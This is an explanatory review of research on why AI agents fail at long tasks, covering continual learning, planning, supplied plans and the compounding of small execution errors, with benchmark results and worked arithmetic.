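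Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing. Several of the researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the papers were poor by simpler standards too, since both exceeded the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, it also ran weak experiments and made no new contribution. The study gives good reason to think that textbook and tool knowledge were not the main limit on these two jobs, but it cannot separate poor judgement from poor planning.

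### Learning on the job

A new engineer also starts out not knowing that the tank's sensor reads high, but soon learns and remembers it. Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the lack of this ability, called continual learning, is a huge bottleneck for language models. In his view, big companies have not rebuilt their work around these models because it is hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of them, not because managers are timid. Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, draws partly on more than a hundred hours spent building small tools for his production work. In an interview quoted by Willison in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he thinks of an agent as an employee or intern, and that current agents cannot yet do such a person's work.

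In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel later pointed to the money AI companies spend on teaching models to use browsers and spreadsheets. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He notes that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. He expects gradual progress, with human-level continual learning perhaps another five to ten years away.

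Advance training could be worthwhile even for a model that learns on the job, because every copy of the model benefits from it, whereas each new employee has to learn the same lesson again. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is less sceptical than Patel, writes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that once he has worked out how to make an AI do something, the problem is solved for good.

Another reply is that an agent can learn without changing its model, by keeping notes or holding more of its experience in a long context window. The SkillsBench results partly support this, because they show that agents can use experience that experts have written down. The evidence is mixed on whether agents can also work out the lessons themselves, as an employee has to.

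*Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) tested agents that saved scripts while doing one task in a simulated world and then reused them on three others. The scripts cut the average number of steps by 30% for making an iron shield, 7% for climbing out and 26% for cooking meat. The agents finished all three tasks even without the scripts, so the comparison shows only a gain in speed. In a test by the research institute Epoch AI, cited by Kirgis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could write down what they had learned from a complex board game but played no better after 30 attempts. *SkillGLoW* (2026) notes that most evidence for learning from past runs comes from tasks that resemble one another. On varied long tasks, little besides general lessons carries over.

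Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Subagents vs Agent Skills*, found that agents follow loaded instructions less reliably as more text accumulates in the context window. Giving each procedure to a subagent worked better, provided the procedure had clearly defined inputs and outputs, though coordination used extra text. *MarkovSim* (2026), a harness for scientific simulations, limits how much text is loaded by having its agent read the instructions for each stage only on entering that stage, and open the guide to the simulation software only when needed. Notes can thus supply much of what an employee knows about a job, but agents are not yet reliable at writing them.

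### Does supplying knowledge rescue long tasks?

If knowledge were the only limit on long tasks, agents given all the facts they need would succeed on long tasks almost as often as on short ones. Suppose that each step of a job needs a fact that the agent has 99% of the time, and that the agent also makes some other mistake on 1% of steps. It will complete 82% of ten-step jobs and 13% of hundred-step jobs. A manual that supplies every missing fact raises these figures to 90% and 37%. The manual helps more on the long job, so knowledge matters there, but the agent still fails far more often on the long job than on the short one, so knowledge is not the only limit.

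*DocOS* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models on 817 desktop tasks that depend on software documentation. The best model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, completed 31% of tasks that take up to four steps and 13% of those that take eight or more. Even with the correct document, the models often failed to turn its instructions into the right actions on the screen. Models this small may struggle just to operate the screen, so the result is weak evidence about stronger agents.

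The best available test is by Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHorizon*. They built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including logistics and manufacturing, and gave five models instructions and scripts for the procedures involved. They measured a task's size by the amount of text that a successful reference program exchanges with its tools. The same procedures can recur in larger tasks with different orders, machines or documents, so a larger task requires more work and more coordination without necessarily requiring new methods. The averages for the five models were:

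| Size of task, in tokens | Parts completed | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 90% | 76% |
| 128,000 | 80% | 56% |
| 256,000 | 71% | 44% |
| 512,000 | 58% | 34% |
| 1 million | 47% | 22% |

Many agents stopped early. On the largest tasks, 54% of failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer had completed less than a quarter of the parts and used less than half of the allowed tool calls. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% had. In the social-media business, agents sometimes ran a supplied script correctly and submitted its exact output, but the next operation rejected it. Most of these rejections concerned the source of earlier data or the current load on an audience. They rose from 3.4% of such submissions on the smallest tasks to 16.5% on the largest.

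Liu, Su and colleagues did not run the tasks without the procedures, so their results cannot show how much the procedures helped at each task size. The procedures may well have raised success on the largest tasks, but agents that had them still completed less than a third as many of the largest tasks as of the smallest. Supplying textbook and tool knowledge was not enough for these models to do as well on long tasks as on short ones.

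## Planning: choosing and revising the order of steps

An agent that has every fact and procedure it needs must still decide what to do first. This is hard partly because an early step that looks useful can use up time, money or trial runs that a better plan would have needed, and the agent may not find out until much later. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three choices at each step, there are 59,049 ten-step sequences and about 3.5 billion twenty-step sequences, so an agent cannot compare them all.

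Suppose the tank agent's controller has an average error of 100 millimetres and the agent has time for two more steps. It can adjust either of two gains, or it can measure how the tank's level responds to the valve.

| First step | Error removed at once | Most the second step can then remove | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust the main gain | 30 mm | 10 mm | 40 mm |
| Adjust the other gain | 20 mm | 15 mm | 35 mm |
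| Identify the tank | 0 mm | 70 mm | 70 mm |

An agent following a greedy policy always takes the step with the largest immediate improvement. Here, it adjusts the main gain and removes 40 millimetres in total. It would have removed 70 if it had started with identification, which brings no immediate improvement. Keeping the two best candidates instead of one does not help here, because both gain adjustments outscore identification after the first step, so the agent drops identification before it leads to any improvement. An agent that compares totals after two steps chooses correctly, but it would choose wrongly if identification itself took two steps, because it would still see no improvement from it.

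### The greedy-policy account

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* argues that the step-by-step reasoning of language models amounts to a greedy policy. The paper formalizes this as an agent that gives each available action *a* in a state *s* a score, û(*s*, *a*), and takes the action with the highest score. The score reflects how plausible the action looks now and isn't guaranteed to reflect what happens later.

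The researchers prove that an agent that always takes its highest-scoring action can do arbitrarily badly. For any two actions that the agent scores differently, they can construct an environment in which the higher-scoring action leads to a dead end and the other leads to a reward one step later. The agent gets nothing, however large the reward is. Beam search, which keeps several partial sequences and ranks them by their scores so far, can fail in the same way if the environment has more attractive dead ends than the number of sequences kept.

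Looking ahead helps, but only as far as the agent looks. Suppose a task has *H* steps, no single step earns more than *R*, and the agent adds up the rewards of the next *k* steps before choosing. In the worst case, it misses at least

*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1) / (*k* + 1)⌋

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. On a task of 101 steps with rewards of up to 10 points, an agent that looks four steps ahead can miss 200 points, and one that looks nine steps ahead can miss 100.

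These proofs show how a greedy agent can fail, but not that language models are greedy. They take the agent's scores as given and construct an environment in which following those scores leads to failure. A model that writes "tuning now may waste the runs" before it scores the options has already taken the future into account. If its scores ranked actions by the total reward they would eventually lead to, taking the highest-scoring action would be the best possible policy. Experiments are needed to determine how short-sighted the scores are.

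The researchers' main experiments used knowledge graphs, which are databases of entities joined by labelled relations. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, an agent might move from the film to the director, then to the director's birthplace, then to the country. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so a missing fact could not cause a failure. They used the same model throughout and changed only how the agent chose its next move. The single-step agent took the highest-scoring move, beam search kept eight partial paths, and the look-ahead agent simulated two moves before choosing.

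Their own remedy, FLARE, looks further and lets what it finds change the first move. At each decision, a language model proposes up to eight moves. FLARE simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three moves long, and the model scores each whole future by comparing it with others. FLARE credits that score to every move along the way. It then makes only the best first move and plans again from the new position, so a poor estimate does not commit it to a whole sequence. To divide the 16 simulations among the moves, it gives each move a priority:

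priority = average score so far + 1.4 × √(log(simulations from this position) / (simulations of this move + 1))

Suppose that after ten simulations one move has averaged 0.6 over seven tries and another has scored 0.4 on its only try. With natural logarithms, their priorities are about 1.35 and 1.90. FLARE tries the second move next because one try is little evidence that it is worse.

The table gives average accuracy over three sets of questions, four models and two agent frameworks, along with measures of how the agents went wrong. A trap is a first move that scores among the highest but leads to a much worse position than some other available move.

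| Method | Accuracy | Chose a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 71.5% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 74.7% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Look-ahead | 77.6% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 83.2% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE added 11.7 points to the accuracy of the single-step agent. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B beat the much larger single-step GPT-4o agent in five of six comparisons and scored 0.1 points lower in the other. FLARE uses more computation per decision, but it also did better than the other methods when total computation was similar. Most of its remaining errors were of a different kind, such as repeating the same steps or stopping before it reached the answer.

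When the researchers also forced every agent to start correctly, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced every agent into a trap, all of them failed. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the table, but it comes from short tasks. Questions in one set need only one or two moves and those in another usually need two to four, so a correct first move can be at least half of the solution. The researchers also designed the traps to be dead ends or long detours. Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step agent yet answered more questions correctly, so first moves do not explain all the differences in accuracy.

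A further test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which some reasonable-looking actions make the goal unreachable. FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting scored 77.4% without FLARE's search, a difference of less than one task out of 200. The researchers say the trained model looks ahead only partially, but its score suggests that training can teach a model much of what FLARE adds. The other models in these experiments were from the 2024 Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o families. The results therefore support a narrower claim than the title's: agents that choose by scoring one step at a time are short-sighted, and language models can avoid this if they learn to consider consequences.

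FLARE also needs a way to simulate the future and judge the results. In a knowledge graph, trying a path requires only computation. If the tank agent needed a trial run for each simulation, its 200 runs would cover 12 decisions at 16 simulations each.

### The older claim that language models cannot plan

Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a broader version of the argument in 2023 and 2024. They gave language models classical planning problems, in which every action has stated preconditions and effects and the planner must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In Blocksworld, the best-known example, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. In 2023 they reported that GPT-4 produced a correct plan in only about 12% of cases on average across their test domains. A 2024 paper from Kambhampati's group was titled *LLMs Can't Plan*.

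Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, have since done far better on these tests. When the same group tested OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems. It solved 52.8% when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, and about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 moves. In 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from a recent planning competition as LAMA, a well-established conventional planner, though it also did worse when they disguised the wording. The claim that language models cannot plan at all no longer holds, but these tests provide complete rules and a definite goal, and most of an agent's long tasks provide neither.

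### Delayed feedback over 500 simulated days

Running a business is a harder test of planning because the company spends money immediately but may wait weeks for the benefits. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. They set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large customers, while competitors raised customers' expectations. The agents had to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations, complaints and sales, so a bad decision might become apparent only when customers left.

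None of the 16 models beat a simple program that used no language model. The program kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted computing capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.76 million. The best single runs by Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $12.63 million, $11.31 million and $2.40 million, and every other model finished below its starting cash. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt in its other two runs. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reported that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all beat the program in an earlier edition of the benchmark, so the ranking depends heavily on the version of the simulation.

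The comparison also favored the program, because the researchers searched over many settings of its rules and reported the best, whereas each agent had to learn the market during a single run. The program's result shows that a modest, consistent strategy could make money, but not how well a newcomer could plan.

Planning seemed to matter. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weaker models did, and their notes contained more "if–then" plans. But the harness cleared the record of the agent's actions every simulated week and kept only the basic instructions and a notes file that the agent could edit, so an agent that abandoned a good strategy may have lost track of it. Even when the simulation was shortened to 50 days, every model tested finished with less money than it started with. Length alone therefore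 cannot explain the losses, although 50 days also leave less time for spending to pay off.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulated year of running a start-up. Only three of 12 models consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. One cause of failure was taking on too much work in parallel, which is a planning mistake even if the agent does each job competently.

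### What a supplied plan adds to long programming tasks

Giving an agent a plan tests the planning explanation more directly. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *LongCLI-Bench* with 20 programming tasks that agents carry out from the command line, such as building projects from scratch, adding features, fixing bugs and reorganising code. The average task involves 104 source files and takes an expert more than 1,000 minutes. To find hard tasks, the researchers started with about 1,000 course assignments and real workflows and removed those that OpenAI's coding agent Codex already handled well.

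Automated tests checked whether the agent had met the new requirements and whether the existing features still worked. A run passed only if it satisfied every test. The best agents, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness, passed 16.7% of the time.

The researchers also scored each run by the share of the new requirements it met. On average across nine combinations of model and harness, half of the runs scored below 30%. That proportion ranged from 38% of runs for Claude Opus 4.6 to 65% for DeepSeek-V3.1, and was above half for only four of the nine combinations. Feng and colleagues conclude that critical failures often come early. That is plausible for tasks in which each part depends on the one before, but the score measures how much of the finished work passes, not when the agent went wrong. A mistake in the last few minutes could stop the whole program from running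 and make it fail most of its tests.

Two agents then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help. In the self-correction condition, the agent saw its test results and tried again, for up to three rounds in total. In the plan condition, people gave the agent the key steps in advance but no detailed code. In the guidance condition, the agent could ask a person for advice up to three times, and the person explained what to do next without writing the code.

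| Help | GPT-5.3-Codex: passed | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6: passed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Self-correction | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Human guidance | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Self-correction improved results by 25 points for one agent and 38 for the other, although the paper's abstract calls the gains marginal. The human plan did only 2 to 3 points better than self-correction, a difference that could easily be chance with 20 tasks. But agents with a plan were clearly faster, taking well under half as long as agents that corrected themselves.

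Most of the improvement from self-correction must have come from the test results rather than the extra attempts. Given three separate attempts without feedback, GPT-5.3-Codex passed only 20% of tasks at least once, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 25%. In practice, an agent will have such results only if someone has already written good tests.

The plan raised the two agents' success by factors of 2.8 and 3.5, which is strong evidence that planning matters on these tasks, though part of the effect may come from knowledge contained in the plan. Even with both a plan and a person to consult, one agent failed half of its runs and the other failed 38%. In some of those runs, the agent may have needed a better plan and never asked for one. But when Feng and colleagues read 50 failed runs, they also found agents that had forgotten earlier constraints, mistaken faults in the computer's set-up for faults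 in the code, or broken features that used to work.

### Web agents that fail with a good plan

Giving web agents a plan did not prevent most of their failures. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) divides a web agent's work into three parts. High-level planning splits a task into subgoals, such as filtering a list of cars by year. Low-level execution turns each subgoal into actions such as clicking and typing. Replanning revises the subgoals after something goes wrong.

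Researchers tested agents on 104 live-website tasks for which experts had marked the essential intermediate results. A language model turned the experts' marks into plans, and the researchers checked and corrected them. The plans averaged three subgoals, and the agents took about seven actions to carry them out. Even with these plans, an agent running GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

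The researchers also compared the human plans with plans that GPT-5 nano wrote for itself. Its plans in ordinary language omitted only 4.2% of the human steps, but 29.4% of their steps matched nothing in the human plan. It planned better in PDDL, a formal language for classical planning that specifies what must be true before each step and what the step changes. Only 15.4% of the steps in its PDDL plans matched nothing in the human plan, and the agent performed almost as well with these plans as with the human ones.

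The agent's individual actions were much worse than its plans. Of its actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page. When it went directly to a web address, the address did not exist 32% of the time. In one in ten failures, it had repeated the same action more than three times. It named an invalid action 34% of the time when it had to write out both the action and its target, compared with 2% when it chose from a numbered list. Even with the list, it often chose arbitrarily when it was unsure.

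Aghzal and colleagues conclude that execution is the main bottleneck, but a single round of replanning also raised success substantially. Although the revised plans resembled the human plans less than the originals did, the agent completed more of their subgoals, probably because it had seen the website by the time it revised them. So a plan that looks right to an expert may not suit the page the agent has to work with.

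### How both results can be true

Feng and colleagues stress how much a plan raised success, whereas Aghzal and colleagues stress how many tasks still failed with one. In the earlier hypothetical example, perfect planning raises an agent's success rate from 20% to 40%. One researcher could correctly report that planning doubles success, and another that 60% of runs fail even with a perfect plan. By the web study's measure, the programming agents also had a serious problem beyond planning, since 42% to 58% of their runs failed even when they had a plan.

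The tasks and the models also differed. Most people could list the three subgoals of buying a gift card, and GPT-5 nano nearly could, so a human plan had little to add. A software project that takes an expert more than 16 hours involves choices about structure and order that can ruin later work. The programming agents were among the strongest of their time, while the web agents ran small, inexpensive models that had to navigate a page from a text description of it. An agent that can carry out a correct plan only 40% of the time cannot raise its success rate above 40% through better planning alone.

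Finally, the researchers define planning and execution differently. The web study counts everything below the level of a subgoal as execution, so an agent that gives up on a shop's own search box and turns to Google has made an execution error, even though it also made a bad decision about what to do next. HORIZON counts even a mistyped command option as a planning error. The same mistake can therefore be evidence for either explanation, depending on which definition is used.

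An experiment that gave the same agents plans at several levels of detail would better separate failures in choosing actions from failures in carrying them out. The agents would receive only the subgoals in one condition and every individual action in another. If they succeeded much more often when the plan listed every action, their main weakness would be choosing actions. If they still failed with a correct and complete list, the fault would lie in how they carried the actions out, since they would have had nothing left to decide.

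## Carrying out known steps: how small errors add up

An agent that already knows every step to take can still mistype a number, skip a line or misread a result. Such slips rarely matter in a ten-step task, but over several hundred steps, an error rate that looks negligible can leave the agent with little chance of finishing without a mistake.

### From one step to hundreds

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that a mistake on one step makes mistakes on other steps no more or less likely, and that a single mistake ruins the job. It then gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *t* steps right with probability

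success after *t* steps = *p*^*t*

To find the longest job that the agent can finish at a success rate *s*, set *p*^*t* equal to *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *t* × ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

horizon length = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its horizon at 50% success is about 69 steps (−0.693 / −0.01005). At 99.9% accuracy per step, the horizon is about 693 steps.

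| Accuracy per step | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

If the tank agent needed 300 correct commands, it would succeed 5% of the time at 99% accuracy per command and 74% of the time at 99.9%.

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A model that improves from 98% to 99% on a test of single steps extends its horizon from 34 steps to 69, even though the gain in its score looks very small. Sinha and colleagues find this encouraging because it means that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress, which is the "illusion" in their title.

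The formula applies no matter why a step fails, whether from a missing fact or a mistyped command. A success rate that falls as *p*^*t* is therefore evidence that failures accumulate, but not that execution errors cause them.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the same arithmetic in 2023 to argue that language models have no future in their current form. He assumed that each token has some probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. In the slides of a later talk, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to posts collected in the Japanese notes *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepted that training can make *e* smaller but denied that it can remove the problem.

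With *e* at 0.001, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer less than once in 20,000 attempts. Reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens before giving a correct answer, so either *e* is far smaller or they recover from many of their mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions whether real errors are independent and unrecoverable. Both the size of *e* and the possibility of recovery depend on what counts as leaving the set of correct answers. *e* may be tiny if an answer that contains a mistake and then its correction still counts as correct, whereas if only flawless text counts, *e* is larger but the model can recover.

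### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues gave models a running-total task that supplies both the knowledge and the plan. It uses a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In one example, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so a model that receives both words should answer 57. If it then receives "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), it should answer −39. In the main experiment, each model from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families did 100 runs and received one word per turn.

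The researchers scored the runs in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. A model that answers 60 instead of 57 and then correctly subtracts 96 fails the task but gets the second turn right.

If errors occurred independently and at a constant rate, turn accuracy would stay level throughout a run. A model with 99% turn accuracy would then take 69 turns to fall to 50% task accuracy. Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, which implies that its turn accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% up to that point. However, the models' turn accuracy declined as the runs went on.

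The near-perfect accuracy on the first step is less impressive than it sounds, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to copy a number from the dictionary. On later turns it also has to add. Sinha and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing each operation separately. Models that only had to look up numbers, or only had to add two supplied numbers, stayed almost perfect over long runs. Accuracy declined slowly when they had to add a supplied number to their own previous total, and faster when they also had to look up the number. The main difficulty was therefore keeping a total up to date while doing something else.

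The researchers also counted formatting violations as errors, and these occurred in roughly a tenth of samples. The share was higher for Qwen3-8B, which sometimes wrote out a calculation such as "39 + 51 = 90" instead of just the total.

Larger models kept carrying out the steps correctly for considerably longer. This is surprising if size mainly helps a model store facts, because the dictionary supplied every fact they needed. Sinha and colleagues suggest that large models may contain redundant circuits that cancel out one another's errors, but taking a majority vote among several answers from a smaller model did not reproduce the benefit.

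### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

Turn accuracy might decline because the record grows longer or because it accumulates the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they chose and measured its accuracy at turn 100. If every earlier answer is correct, any decline since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as they make more of the earlier answers wrong, the mistakes also lower accuracy.

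Both causes mattered. Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect, but they too became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to the way developers train language models to continue a text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. Larger models are better at matching their context, so size alone does not fix the problem.

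Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, cannot explain why Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% so soon. Task accuracy depends only on when the first mistake comes, and until then the model's history contains no mistakes to influence it. Self-conditioning matters more on jobs where the agent can repair errors, because one mistake raises the chance of others before the agent notices it.

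The reasoning versions of Qwen3, which are trained to reason before they answer, were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Instructing Gemma3 models to think step by step did not protect them from the effect of earlier errors. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the Qwen3 models from continuing the text towards solving the task. Or they may have been less exposed to earlier turns, because the researchers removed the reasoning of those turns from the record and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, though this works only when the latest total contains everything the model needs. Sinha and colleagues write in their paper that reasoning "fixes" self-conditioning, but in the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version they claim only that reasoning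 models "self-condition less".

The evidence from realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' annotations of failed runs, looking for agents that repeated a mistake until the run failed. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on a shopping test and 48% on the simulated household chores of ALFWorld. One shopping agent kept rephrasing its search and paging through irrelevant results. But that agent may just have had a bad plan, and nobody edited its history to test whether its earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

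### How many steps fit in one reply

The turn-by-turn test gives a model one small piece of work at a time. Sinha and colleagues also gave models a long list of words all at once and searched for the longest list each model could sum correctly in at least 80% of attempts. Frontier models made 20 to 50 attempts each. The last column of the table shows the rate of uncorrected errors for each length, calculated with the formula above.

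| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not get past six steps. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, completed more than 100.

A model could in theory learn to add a whole list in parallel, so a high score may not show that it can carry out steps that depend on each other. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested models on multiplying chains of 2 × 2 matrices, which is probably harder to do in parallel. Without reasoning, no model could multiply even two matrices, but with reasoning, models handled much longer chains. The researchers caution that their findings describe current models and that training on such tasks might change the results.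 An ordinary agent would write a short program to do the sum, which would avoid the arithmetic errors. It would still have to call the right tools with the right inputs, though, and much real work is too vague to hand to a program.

Several 2026 studies are relevant to these findings, but none repeats the running-total test on that year's leading models. *Think Fast* (Gould and Ward, 2026) tested frontier models without written reasoning on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 reached a 50% time horizon of just over three minutes, and the horizon of frontier models has doubled about once a year. Models can therefore do more without written reasoning than they could in 2025, but still only on short tasks.

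Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, gave the small Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to add two numbers, copy some text, spot records it had already seen and write down how many records it had processed. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, even though Sinha and colleagues' models often lost their running total. The count rises by one each time, so the model can continue an obvious pattern. The error rate on the additions stayed at about 0.4% to 0.5% per step with no clear trend, so a constant error rate describes some operations fairly well.

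However, when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In another experiment, he added 10 to the count once, partway through each run. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs, unless each later message included a reminder of the true count. Those later steps were all correct by Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy, but the one error persisted, as the formula assumes by treating any mistake as fatal.

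Newer models also perform worse as sequences lengthen. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D scenes in which one mechanical event sets off the next. At 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra without a harness and Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness each scored roughly a fifth of what they scored on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra declined much less in its Codex harness. But the models had to design each chain of events themselves, so planning and knowledge of mechanics may account for some of the decline.

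### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle starts with a stack of disks on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues asked reasoning models to write out every move and found that success collapsed at seven or eight disks. They concluded that the models' reasoning broke down as problems became more complex. Critics answered that the models had run out of room to write, or had made mistakes while carrying out a procedure they knew.

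Token limits plausibly explain failures on the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, and at ten tokens a move the solution would exceed 300,000 tokens. But token limits are unlikely to explain failures on eight-disk puzzles, which take only 255 moves. Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move on these usually came around move 40, long before the model could have reached any limit. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise reports that token limits were not the main constraint for models given 30,000 tokens.

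Slips explain the sudden collapse better. If a model makes errors at a constant rate and half of its runs contain a wrong move by move 40, its accuracy is about 98.3% per move. The table compares this model with one that gets 99.9% of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Success at 98.3% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 58% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 34% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 11% | 88% |
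| 8 | 255 | 1% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | less than 0.1% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | less than 0.1% | 2% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. A constant error rate per move therefore looks like a sharp drop when success is plotted against the number of disks. The more accurate model, with about a seventeenth of the error rate, reaches the same drop only four disks later.

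The models also seem to have known the method. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports a preliminary test in which Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and others wrote a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, with very high accuracy and in under 5,000 tokens. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it rather than derived it. The comment also argues that a long solution does not make a problem hard, since a simple rule determines each move in the puzzle. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point, which is hard to explain if the models merely lacked a plan.

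In the Tower of Hanoi, a model that had memorised the solutions to small puzzles could make the first 31 moves of the eight-disk solution without knowing how to continue, because those moves are the five-disk solution, perhaps with two pegs swapped. This weakens Sinha and colleagues' argument that a model must know the plan if it follows it for many moves.

A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell what went wrong. Qwen3-4B attempted the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks and, according to the annotation, made 22 correct moves before trying to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. But in a correct solution disk 5 leaves the first peg on move 16, so the model probably went wrong earlier. It then made 40 more invalid moves and announced at move 63 that it had finished. The shortest solution for six disks takes 63 moves, so the model may have been following the outline of a shorter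 solution.

Slips at a steady rate do not explain everything either. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had models solve the puzzle in stages, which shortened each reply. The models wrote more per stage as the puzzles got harder, but wrote less once the puzzles were too hard for them, a drop that occasional slips alone would not cause. The paper interprets this partly as the models recognising that the task was beyond them.

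### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the same arithmetic to METR's time horizons. He measured tasks in minutes of human working time instead of steps, and assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

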